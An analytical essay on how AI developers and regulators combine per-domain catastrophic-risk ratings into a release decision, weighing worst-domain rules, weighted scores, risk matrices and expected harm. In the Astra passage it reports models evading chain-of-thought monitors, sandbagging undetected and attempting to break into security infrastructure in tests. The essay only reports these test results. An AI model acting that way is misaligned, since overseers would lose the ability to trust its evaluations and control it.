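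The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, requires more of its signatories than either scheme does. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter, companies that sign the code must define levels or other criteria for each systemic risk, add a safety margin, and determine whether each identified risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. They may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. But the code doesn't prescribe a method for combining the judgements about individual risks into a judgement about the overall risk.

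OpenAI's public compliance summary shows how easily a company can overlook the second judgement, about overall risk. To decide whether to accept the remaining risk, OpenAI reviews the risk levels "for each systemic risk category" and applies safety margins. The passage describes no step for combining the categories. A company could reply that the overall risk is acceptable if each risk is, but whether that's true depends on how the risks add up.

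### How far the total can exceed the worst domain

Suppose each domain has a known annual probability of a catastrophe, p₁ to pₙ. The probability of at least one catastrophe in any domain during the year then lies between two limits:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ.

The lower limit holds because every year with a catastrophe in any one domain is also a year with at least one catastrophe, so the combined probability can't be smaller than any single domain's. The upper limit, known as Boole's inequality, holds because adding the probabilities counts a year with two catastrophes twice, so the sum can be too high but never too low.

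| Annual probability of at least one catastrophe | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit: the largest domain probability | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| If the domains are independent | just under 0.36% | just under 0.15% |
| Upper limit: the sum | 0.36% | 0.15% |

Model A's total risk is at the lower limit, 0.09%, if all four catastrophes always happen in the same years, and at the upper limit, 0.36%, if no two ever do. If the catastrophes are independent, the total is almost exactly the upper limit, because two rare events seldom coincide by chance.

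A company that follows the worst-domain rule releases Model A and withholds Model B, yet A may be more than twice as likely to cause a catastrophe of some kind. This isn't certain, because the two ranges overlap. Over 10,000 years, Model A's four domains would produce 36 catastrophes on average and Model B's would produce 15. For A to have no more catastrophic years than B, its 36 catastrophes would have to fall in 15 or fewer of those years, an average of at least 2.4 in each. How plausible that is depends on the causes that the domains share, which the section on dependence discusses. The comparison also gives a catastrophe with 5,000 deaths the same weight as one with a million, so A could be more likely to cause a catastrophe without doing more harm.

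The same limits imply that if each of the four domains stays within 0.1%, the total stays within 0.4%. For a regulator who would accept 0.4%, these ceilings are enough, and the company's reply about the overall risk would be correct. A regulator who wants the total within 0.1% could set each ceiling at 0.025%, and then both models would fail. This works without knowing how the domains depend on each other, but it is strict. A model with a probability of 0.03% in one domain and zero in the rest would also fail, although its total is within 0.1%. Unequal ceilings would avoid some of these unnecessary failures, but somebody would have to decide how to divide the 0.1% among the domains.

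### Redrawing the domains

Assessors choose how many domains to use and what goes in each. OpenAI tracks three categories, and the Shanghai laboratory assessed seven. Anthropic counts sabotage under autonomy, while in the invented example misalignment is a separate domain. Under a worst-domain rule, these choices can affect the overall judgment more than differences between the models do.

If we merged autonomy and misalignment in Model A, the combined domain would have a probability of up to 0.18%. The merged domain would exceed the 0.1% ceiling unless the two catastrophes nearly always happened in the same year. In Model B, we could split biology into known weapons and new ones, as Anthropic does. If each accounted for half of the 0.12%, both would fall below the ceiling.

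| Division of the domains | Model A: highest probability | Model B: highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four domains, as given | 0.09%, passes | 0.12%, fails |
| Autonomy and misalignment merged | 0.18%, fails | 0.12%, fails |
| Biology split in two | 0.09%, passes | 0.06%, passes |
| Both changes | 0.18%, fails | 0.06%, passes |

The table assumes that no two catastrophes happen in the same year. Making both changes reverses the original verdicts, although every underlying risk stays the same.

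A developer can redraw domains without bad intentions. In 2025 OpenAI split its old autonomy category, reasoning that self-improvement poses a distinct danger and needs its own tests. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research. These are sensible reasons for organising laboratory work, but they do not affect how much risk is acceptable.

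Splitting a domain's ceiling along with the domain partly solves this problem. If known and new biological weapons each had a ceiling of 0.05%, Model B would fail as before. This is easy when the ceilings are probabilities but usually not when they are ratings, because nobody knows what half of "medium" would be.

### Changes that the highest rating does not register

Model B would keep its overall rating of 3 even if its developer eliminated the cyber, autonomy and misalignment risks. It would also keep that rating if the developer let all three rise from 0.01% to 0.09%, which would raise the upper limit on the total risk from 0.15% to 0.39%. But reducing the biological risk from 0.12% to 0.099% would lower the rating to 2 and clear the model for release. A company that wants a better rating will therefore put its effort into biology, even if that effort would do more good elsewhere.

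Astra is a real example, with changes in both directions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports two tests in which Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In the other test, which OpenAI built from the hardest tasks of a hacking evaluation, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

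Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra controlled that text better than Sol did and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage the testers had requested. These findings make the favorable alignment results harder to rely on, though the evasion occurred largely in tests that called for it.

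Astra was rated Critical in cyber, so its highest rating would have been the same if only the improvement or only the deterioration had occurred. Readers know about both because OpenAI published the separate findings. The top level of a scale also hides differences within a single domain, since a successor with far greater hacking skills than Astra's would be rated Critical too.

Testing errors are a further problem. Because the highest rating decides, one team's mistake can make the overall rating too high, and the chance of this grows with the number of domains. If each team has a 5% chance of rating a harmless model too high, and the teams err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% with four domains and about 30% with seven. One team's mistake can also make the overall rating too low. If the biologists had mistakenly rated Model B a 2, its three other ratings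 would not have revealed the error.

### Why a company might keep the rule anyway

The main attraction of the worst-domain rule is that low risk in one domain can't offset high risk in another. A model that could help somebody start a pandemic doesn't become safer because it is bad at hacking, but its weak hacking would lower its score under an average, which the next section covers. Anyone who wants each danger to be able to stop a release on its own needs a maximum, separate ceilings, or something close to them.

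Refusing to let low risk in one domain offset high risk in another gives awkward results near the limit. A model at 0.101% in one domain and zero in the other three fails, while a model at 0.099% in all four passes, even though its total risk may be almost four times as high. Few people would defend both verdicts on their merits. Defenders of the rule can say that any ceiling produces hard cases near it, but this difference is too large to dismiss as a rounding problem.

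The rule is also easy to check. It uses no weights that people could dispute, so an outsider who has the four ratings can quickly work out the overall verdict. A critic needs sound evidence about only one domain to show that a model should have failed, so a biologist who knows nothing about cyber can challenge a release. The company that wants to proceed has the larger burden, because it needs evidence from every domain to show that the model should pass.

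With four domains, the probability for the worst one understates the total chance of a catastrophe by a factor of four at most, because the sum of n probabilities can't exceed n times the largest. Estimates of the domain probabilities are very uncertain, and a company whose figures could easily be wrong by more than a factor of four may reasonably tolerate this error, though it could avoid it by adding up four numbers it already has. The error becomes harder to excuse as the number of domains grows.

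The case for letting the worst domain decide is stronger when the ratings have no probabilities behind them, since such ratings can't be added. If the teams can agree that a "medium" in one domain is as serious as a "medium" in another, but on nothing more precise, they can take the highest rating as the overall level without claiming to know more than they do.

### A bank regulator that relaxed a similar rule

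The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, used a rule of this type for years before changing it. Since 2018 it has graded the largest bank holding companies on three components, which are capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The four possible grades are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2". Unlike the older CAMELS rating for banks, the system has no composite grade, but the three component grades determine whether a firm counts as "well managed". A firm that loses this status faces limits on acquisitions and new activities.

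Until 2025 a firm needed one of the top two grades in every component to keep its status, so its worst component decided the outcome. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Board adopted a final rule that allows one deficient-1 grade if the other two components have passing grades. A firm still loses its status if any component is graded deficient-2.

Supporters of the change, including Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, argued that the old standard didn't match the condition of the firms. A bank with plenty of capital and ready cash could lose its "well managed" status over one weakness, often in governance, and be classed with banks in real trouble. Governor Michael Barr, who had held Bowman's post before her, voted against the rule. He thought it would weaken supervision by letting firms with a serious deficiency pass as well managed, and would give them less reason to fix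 the problem.

Applied to the four AI domains, the relaxed rule would allow one rating of 3 as long as the others are 2 or lower. Models A and B would then both pass. A model with a risk just under 1% in biology and just under 0.1% in each of the other domains would also pass. Its total risk could be almost 1.3%, more than three times what the strict ceilings permit.

The banking argument for leniency is hard to apply to AI models. Capital absorbs losses whatever caused them, including losses from poor controls, so a bank's strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. A model's poor hacking skills do nothing to reduce the harm if somebody uses it to build a pathogen. Barr's worry does apply to models, however. Weak controls at a bank also make its reported capital and liquidity less trustworthy, and a misaligned model that underperforms on purpose could likewise make its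 biology and cyber ratings less trustworthy, so misalignment would be a poor choice if a company did decide to forgive one bad domain.

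## Adding weighted scores

The Federal Reserve's relaxed rule lets two sound components make up for one deficient one. A weighted score allows this kind of offsetting everywhere. Each domain gets a score sᵢ and a weight wᵢ, the weights sum to 1, and the overall verdict is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Adding weighted scores lets a good result in one domain offset a bad result in another, which decision theorists call compensation. In the invented example, a higher score means more risk. If each of the four domains has a weight of a quarter, Model A scores 2 and Model B scores 1.5, because B has a 3 in biology and a 1 everywhere else. B therefore looks safer than A, although the worst-domain rule ranked it as riskier.

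| Weights | Numbers for levels 1 to 4 | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| Biology 0.7, the others 0.1 each | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2.4 | A |
| Equal | 1, 2, 6, 20 | 2 | 2.25 | A |

The reversal in the second row reflects a real disagreement that people can argue about, since someone who gives biology a weight of 0.7 cares more about pandemics than someone who gives it 0.25. The third row is more troubling because it involves no change in anyone's views. The four levels are only ordinal, so numbering them 1, 2, 6, 20 is as accurate as numbering them 1, 2, 3, 4.

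Practitioners number the same levels in different ways. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists scales that start at 0, run downwards, are centred on 0, or double at every step. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the weights are equal, Model B scores 1.75 and still looks safer than Model A.

Suppose the two lowest levels keep the numbers 1 and 2, level 3 gets the number L, and biology has weight w. The order then flips, and model B looks riskier than A, whenever w(L − 1) is greater than 1. With the usual L of 3, this happens when biology has more than half the weight. If the weights are equal, it happens when L is greater than 5.

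Compensation can also hide a very dangerous result. A model with a 4 in biology and a 1 in the other domains has at least a 1% chance a year of causing a biological catastrophe. With equal weights and the usual numbers, it scores 1.75, so it looks safer than Model A. A company could lower the score to 1.6 by adding a fifth domain in which the model is harmless. Under the worst-domain rule, a company would instead gain by leaving domains out.

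Using the probabilities as scores would avoid the arbitrary numbering. With the same weights of 0.7 and 0.1, Model A then scores 0.09% and Model B 0.087%. This makes B marginally safer, whereas the ratings favoured A. The ratings put B's biological risk a whole level above A's, but its probability is only 0.12%, against 0.09% for A.

### What makes a sum legitimate

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory of weighted scores in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. A weighted sum is a sound guide to choice only if the scores, the weights and the decision-maker's preferences meet certain conditions.

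The distances between scores must reflect how much worse each level is than the one below it. If a board numbers the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, it assumes that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as bad as the step from level 2 to level 3. If it thinks the second step is four times as bad as the first, it should score the first three levels 1, 2, 6. Once the board has settled the distances, the scores form an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius.

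A weighted sum also requires the board's preferences in one domain to be independent of the levels in the others. At a minimum, the board should prefer a lower biological risk whatever the cyber rating is, which nobody is likely to dispute. With three or more domains, the trade-off the board would accept between any two must also stay the same whatever the remaining ratings are.

Misalignment and autonomy are likely to break this condition. Suppose a board can lower a model's biological rating by one level if it accepts a misalignment rating one level higher. It might accept the trade if the model can do little without supervision, and refuse if the model can work alone for weeks. No fixed set of weights can reproduce both answers. The problem is smaller if assessors score each domain by the probability of a catastrophe, as in the invented example, because the misalignment figure already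 reflects how autonomous the model is. But developers mostly rate capabilities, and adding those ratings leaves out the interaction between misalignment and autonomy. In *Managing a Portfolio of Risks*, Keisler and Linkov give simple addition as an example of the simplified assumptions managers use when they combine risks from several sources.

Finally, the weights have to be exchange rates between the scores. Weights of 0.7 for biology and 0.1 for cyber mean that one point of biological score counts as much as seven points of cyber score. People who assign weights by "importance" usually mean something less precise than this.

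### Setting weights by swings

Decision analysts use a procedure called swing weighting to get weights that work as rates of exchange. It asks people to compare specific improvements, which they can picture, and never asks how important biology is. For the four AI domains it might go like this:

1. The board fixes the worst and best level it will consider in each domain. Since level 4 runs all the way up to certainty, the board has to choose a definite figure for the worst case, such as 2% a year.
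2. It imagines a model at the worst level in all four domains.
3. It decides which domain it would move from worst to best if it could move only one. Suppose it picks biology. That improvement, or "swing", gets 100 points.
4. It rates the other three swings against the first. Suppose each gets 14 points.
5. It checks the answers against each other. The three smaller swings add up to 42 points, so the board should prefer the biological swing to the other three combined. If it hesitates, it goes back to step 4.
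6. It divides each number by the total of 142, which gives weights of about 0.7 for biology and 0.1 for each of the others.

The board also has to score the levels in between, by judging how much of the full swing each one achieves.

The weights depend on the range of ratings under consideration. Suppose the company decides never to consider a model rated above 2 in biology. If the steps between levels are equal, the biological swing is now a third of what it was and gets 33 points instead of 100. Its weight falls to 0.44, and the others rise to about 0.19 each. A board that had weighted by importance would have left its weights unchanged, because pandemics are as deadly as before, and would have given biology far too much influence.

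Swing weighting shows which trades one group of people would make, and another group may answer differently. It also requires each person to answer, so a board member who refuses on principle to trade human control for lives cannot complete step 4. Averaging her colleagues' answers would leave out her view.

### Risk matrices that rank hazards backwards

The scores in a weighted sum often come from a risk matrix, a table with frequency along one side, severity along the other, and a colour or priority in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that organisations used these tables in areas as different as terrorism and highway construction, though little research had tested whether they improved decisions. He also showed that a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order.

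One of his cases, which Krisper retells, uses a matrix from an American military standard to compare two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating. The small leak is rated negligible in severity and medium in overall risk, while the large one is rated high risk. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, over five times as much as the large one.

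In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) describe Cox's more general example, which has two levels of frequency and two of severity, both on scales from 0 to 1. A hazard is a low risk if both ratings are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. Suppose worse accidents are rarer, with frequency equal to 0.75 minus severity, and each scale divides into low and high at 0.5.

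| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Severity × frequency | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| In between | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.065 | Medium |

On this line, any hazard that the matrix rates medium has a smaller risk than any it rates low. Someone using the matrix to choose between them would do better by tossing a coin. The assumption is plausible for AI too, since we would expect the worst catastrophes to be the rarest.

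Cox also set out conditions for colouring a matrix so that it at least separates the highest risks from the lowest. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains them readably. Every red cell must contain greater risks than any green cell, the colours must not jump straight from green to red, and equal risks at the two extremes must have the same colour. Even these modest conditions require the whole bottom row to be green, including the cell for the greatest severity, because that row contains probabilities close to zero. A consistent matrix would therefore give its lowest rating to any pandemic in the least likely row, however many people it might kill. Many published matrices are not consistent. *Risk management*, an article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, reports that most of the papers examined had coloured their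 cells illogically, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as his argument requires, yet the matrix still placed the larger risks in the higher category. They found a reversal only after adding four artificial cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. The lowest category still contained risks that differed by a factor of about 1,000.

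According to the international standard on risk assessment techniques, users of a risk matrix cannot say how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one. This limitation applies directly to weighted scores, because averaging ratings assumes such an equivalence. For example, with equal weights and levels scored 1, 2 and 3, two domains that improve from level 2 to level 1 exactly cancel one domain that worsens from level 1 to level 3.

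In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) showed that organisations that score their options for reducing risk, then fund them from the top of the list down, may not get the best set of options when the effects are uncertain and correlated. Suppose a company can afford two safeguards and needs only one of them to work. X and Y each have an 80% chance of working, but both rely on the same detector, so they work or fail together. Z has a 70% chance and relies on nothing they use. If the company follows the ranking, it funds X and Y and has an 80% chance of protection. X and Z would give it 94%. However carefully the company scores each safeguard on its own, the scores can't show that X and Y fail together.

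### The score for software flaws

Security teams have argued for years about a similar formula. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, an association of security teams, grades the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3, an analyst described a flaw by choosing words from ordered lists, and each word was replaced with a number. For example, a flaw got 0.85 for access if an attacker could exploit it over a network, and 0.2 if the attacker needed physical access. The formula then multiplied and added the numbers to produce the score.

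In *Time to Change the CVSS?*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) objected that nobody had justified this formula, either in theory or with data. A contributor to a security mailing list, in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, agreed with an earlier version of their critique and called the system a buggy way of squeezing complex qualitative information onto a number line. The critics also argued, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, that too many organisations treat the base score, which describes a flaw's technical severity, as a measure of their own risk. For example, a company faces no risk from a severe flaw in a program it doesn't run.

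Mell, Spring and colleagues later tested the formula in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* by comparing its scores with the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS. The scores differed from that opinion by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, which the team considered close enough to validate the formula as a summary of what the maintainers believed. This partly answers the objection that the formula is arbitrary, but it does not show that the maintainers' beliefs predict which flaws do harm, and it does not address the misuse.

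In version 4, released in November 2023, FIRST replaced the formula with a table of scores for 270 groups of flaws. Analysts still describe a flaw in words, but their descriptions now determine which group it belongs to. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, explains that six sets of metrics determine the group. To build the table, FIRST asked experts to compare flaws from different groups and used their answers to rank the groups. A small adjustment then separates flaws within a group. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that this adjustment should not exceed the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

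The experts now judge whole combinations of items, so nobody has to defend a weight for each one. FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the description behind it. The new version does less to prevent misuse, because a company can still rank its flaws by base score without considering its own circumstances.

Spring and several of the same critics also designed a system with no score. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) uses decision trees, in which a few answers in words determine how urgently to act. According to CERT/CC, the design's aims include producing decisions as outputs and not turning words into numbers without justification.

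An AI company could do the same for its four domains. Four ratings with four levels each allow 256 combinations, and the company could write "release", "restrict" or "withhold" beside each one before it tests a model. The table could treat high autonomy combined with high misalignment as worse than the sum of the two, which a weighted sum can't do. Filling it in would take some work, although many rows would be obvious. Outsiders could then check every decision against the table, but it would not show which of two releasable models is safer.

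### Limiting compensation, and what it costs

A company that wants to keep a numerical score can make it harder for good results to cancel bad ones. The United Nations Development Programme did this in 2010 with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income for each country. It replaced the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A very low score in one area then lowers the total more than an equally large surplus in another raises it.

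Before taking the geometric mean, the AI risk ratings need to be reversed so that higher numbers mean safer. The geometric mean of the original ratings would reduce the effect of a high-risk domain and make Model B look even better. Level 1 therefore earns four safety points and level 4 earns one. The model with a 4 in biology and a 1 elsewhere shows the difference.

| Method, with higher scores meaning safer | Model A | Model B | Model with a 4 in biology |
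|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, levels worth 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Geometric mean, levels worth 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3.36 | 2.83 |
| Geometric mean, levels worth 6, 5, 4, 3 | 5 | 5.42 | 5.05 |

The geometric mean ranks the dangerous model below Model A, which is the result most people would want. But adding two points to every level puts the dangerous model back on top, while an ordinary average would keep the same order after such a change. The geometric mean requires a scale with a true zero, which is a stronger requirement than meaningful distances between levels, and safety ratings have no true zero.

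It also changes how large a gain in one score is needed to offset a loss in another, in ways that users may not notice. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new Human Development Index valued longer lives much less in poor countries than in rich ones. A poor country whose health system collapsed could still rise in the index if its income grew a little.

The ELECTRE methods, which Bernard Roy began developing in France in the 1960s, use vetoes, a blunter remedy. They compare options two at a time. One option outranks another if it is better in domains with enough combined weight and not too much worse in any other domain. Suppose a company weights the four domains equally and requires 70% of the weight. Model B is better than Model A in three domains, which carry 75% of the weight, but one level worse in biology. If a one-level disadvantage there is enough for a veto, B does not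 outrank A. A doesn't outrank B either, because it is better in only 25% of the weight, so the method doesn't rank the two. If a veto requires a two-level disadvantage, B outranks A. The result in this case therefore depends on where someone sets the veto threshold.

A simpler version adds a veto to an average. For example, a company might release a model only if its average is 2 or lower and no domain is at level 4. Models A and B both pass, and the model with a 4 in biology fails. However, a model with two 3s and two 1s also passes, although it exceeds its ceiling in two domains. Lowering the veto to level 3 would stop that model, but the rule would then be equivalent to separate ceilings, because ratings of 2 or lower can't average more than 2.

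A company can keep the score and publish a sensitivity test showing how much the result depends on the disputed choices. For the invented models, it could report that B looks safer as long as biology has less than half the weight. It should also vary the numbers assigned to the levels. With a weight of 0.4 for biology, the order reverses once level 3 counts for more than 3.5. The test takes very little work, but it can leave the company without a verdict. If reasonable board members would choose biology weights anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the ratings do not determine which model is safer. A ranking holds for every choice of positive weights and every renumbering only if one model is at least as safe in all the domains and safer in at least one.

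### Report cards for AI companies

The best-known published averages in AI safety are grades for companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine developers in six domains, using 37 indicators. These domains are areas of company practice, such as governance and information sharing, not the four risk domains. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every domain. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers on the American school scale (A is 4, F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

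Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Averaging lets high grades in some domains make up for low ones in others, which makes a large difference here. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. These would be the overall grades if each company were judged by its worst domain. Meta, which averages a D+, would then get the same F as Mistral, which came last.

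Equal weighting is also a choice. It makes information sharing, where the indicators include whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey, count as much as existential safety. Because the domain grades are public, readers can test how other weights would change the ranking. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so it stays ahead of OpenAI under nearly any weights. The order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) depends much more on the weights. Alibaba has the better grade in governance, and a little more weight there could put it ahead. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers cannot test how much each reviewer influenced the results. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts set their own weights and treating companies consistently.

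SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, fixes its weights in advance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used its method to assess the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The weights are nested, as a scoring sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows. Risk identification counts for 25% of the total. Within it, the search for unknown risks counts for 20%, internal work for 70% of that, and an adequate method for 70% of the internal work. The adequacy of that method determines about 2.5% of the final grade. Outsiders can recalculate everything with other weights, a clear advantage over the reviewers' private judgement. However, readers may assume from such exact percentages that somebody has measured the trade-offs.

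Neither scorecard measures how dangerous a company's models are. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The index includes some safety benchmark results, but its risk assessment grade depends on how thoroughly a company tests for dangerous capabilities, not on how many it finds. A company could earn a good grade by testing carefully and reporting alarming results. Anthropic ranks first, and its Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. Mistral's F reflects weak benchmark results and the lack of a full safety framework, and is not evidence that its models are more likely than Anthropic's to cause a catastrophe.

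## Converting every domain into expected harm

The report cards grade what companies do. Expected harm is an attempt to measure the danger itself. An assessor multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and adds the results:

E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ,

where pᵢ is the annual probability of a catastrophe in domain i and hᵢ is its size in a common unit. This is still a weighted sum, with the probabilities as scores and the sizes of the harms as weights. But nobody has to number rating levels or decide how "important" biology is. The hard part is finding the numbers, which takes five steps:

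1. Describe the scenarios, each as a chain of events from the model to the harm.
2. Estimate how likely each scenario is in a year, with the model and without it. The company answers for the difference.
3. Estimate the deaths, the financial losses and any other damage.
4. Choose an exchange rate that turns all the damage into one unit.
5. Multiply each probability by its harm, and add.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that scenarios and estimates should be used together. Estimates are incomplete without scenarios, and trade-offs can't be judged from scenarios alone. The example of Models A and B uses invented figures in place of both, so only the arithmetic remains.

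| Domain | Deaths if it happens | Model A: expected deaths a year | Model B: expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1,000,000 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Cyber | 5,000 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Autonomy | 10,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Misalignment | 100,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | | about 1,004 | about 1,212 |

Model B's expected harm is about 21% higher than Model A's, so this method ranks the two models in the same order as the worst-domain rule. Biology makes up 90% of A's total and 99% of B's. Both totals are averages that differ greatly from a typical year. Model A causes no catastrophe in about 996 years out of 1,000, and its 1,004 deaths are an average over those years and the few in which a catastrophe occurs.

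Total expected harm doesn't depend on whether the domains are independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even if all four catastrophes tend to happen together. But adding the domains' harms assumes that two catastrophes in the same year do no more damage than they would separately, which might be false if a cyberattack shut hospitals during a pandemic. Dependence also affects how bad the worst years are, which matters to anyone who sets limits by value-at-risk, as insurers do.

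The ranking of the two models is fragile. If a misalignment catastrophe kills more than 360,000 people instead of 100,000, Model A becomes the more dangerous one. More generally, A is worse whenever the combined deaths from one cyber, one autonomy and one misalignment catastrophe exceed three-eighths of the deaths from one biological catastrophe. The death toll of a misalignment catastrophe is the least certain figure in the example, and an error of a factor of four would not be surprising.

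### What a death is worth in dollars

Economists usually convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not from the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. In recent years, American regulators have used values somewhat above $10 million.

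Valuing deaths by willingness to pay works better for a new guard rail than for a pandemic, because people's behaviour reveals what they would pay to avoid tiny risks to themselves but not what they would pay to keep a million strangers alive. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so a strict application values a death in a poor country at less than one in a rich country. An assessor can avoid this by using one value for everybody, but that value would then rest on a moral decision rather than on measured willingness to pay.

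The dollar value assigned to each death can matter more than the economic estimates. For COVID-19, Anthropic cites figures ranging from $8.5 trillion of lost world output over two years to $28 trillion over six, along with an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths. At $10 million each, those deaths add $70 trillion to $130 trillion. Leaving them out, or valuing them at a tenth of that, gives a much lower estimate of the pandemic's harm.

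Thresholds in laws and surveys often set a number of casualties beside a sum of money, but they are a doubtful source of exchange rates between the two. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, covers the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage, which works out to $20 million per casualty. The RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025, originally set its threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, which works out to $10 million per casualty. New York has since rewritten the act to follow California's law more closely.

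Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a much lower ratio of dollars to deaths. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks and defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
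| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions | about $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Legal thresholds are a poor guide to the value of a life, even though New York's once implied half as much money per death as California's. A threshold sets the point at which duties begin. Legislators choose the death and dollar figures so that serious incidents cross them, and the two don't need to be equally bad. Incidents with 60 deaths and 60,000 deaths both count, and the threshold doesn't measure how much worse the second is. The harm levels used by Saeri and colleagues are also inconsistent with each other. The upper end of "substantial" harm, at 99 casualties or $100 million, implies about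 $1 million per person, while the upper end of "severe" harm, at a million deaths or $10 billion, implies $10,000. They acknowledge that the anchors at each level may not be equivalent.

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that lawmakers define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. In its own Risk Reports, the company sets aside the legal definitions and uses the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

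The dollar value placed on a death can determine how the invented models rank. Suppose the cyber catastrophe kills nobody and costs $50 billion, which equals 5,000 deaths at $10 million each, and the harm in the other domains consists only of deaths.

| Dollars per death | Cyber catastrophe, in deaths | Model A: expected deaths a year | Model B: expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2,500 | 1,001 | 1,211 |
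| $10 million | 5,000 | 1,004 | 1,212 |
| $100,000 | 500,000 | 1,449 | 1,261 |

Doubling the value of a life from $10 million to $20 million hardly changes the comparison, because cyber harm is a small part of either total. The order reverses only if a life is valued below about $190,000. An assessor who published this break-even value would spare readers an argument about whether $10 million or $20 million is correct, since B is worse at both.

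### From test results to annual probabilities

In its February report, Anthropic defines expected damages as in the formula above. It sometimes estimates them roughly and sometimes reasons informally about which threats combine high likelihood with large damage. It uses expected damages to choose which threats deserve most attention, but gives its verdicts on those threats in words such as "low".

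A trial Anthropic describes shows why numerical estimates of expected harm are scarce. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, although every plan contained critical failures. The scores show a clear effect, but they don't give the probability of any real-world event. Anthropic names three obstacles to estimating that probability from them: it doesn't know how skilled real attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory experience matters, and testers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

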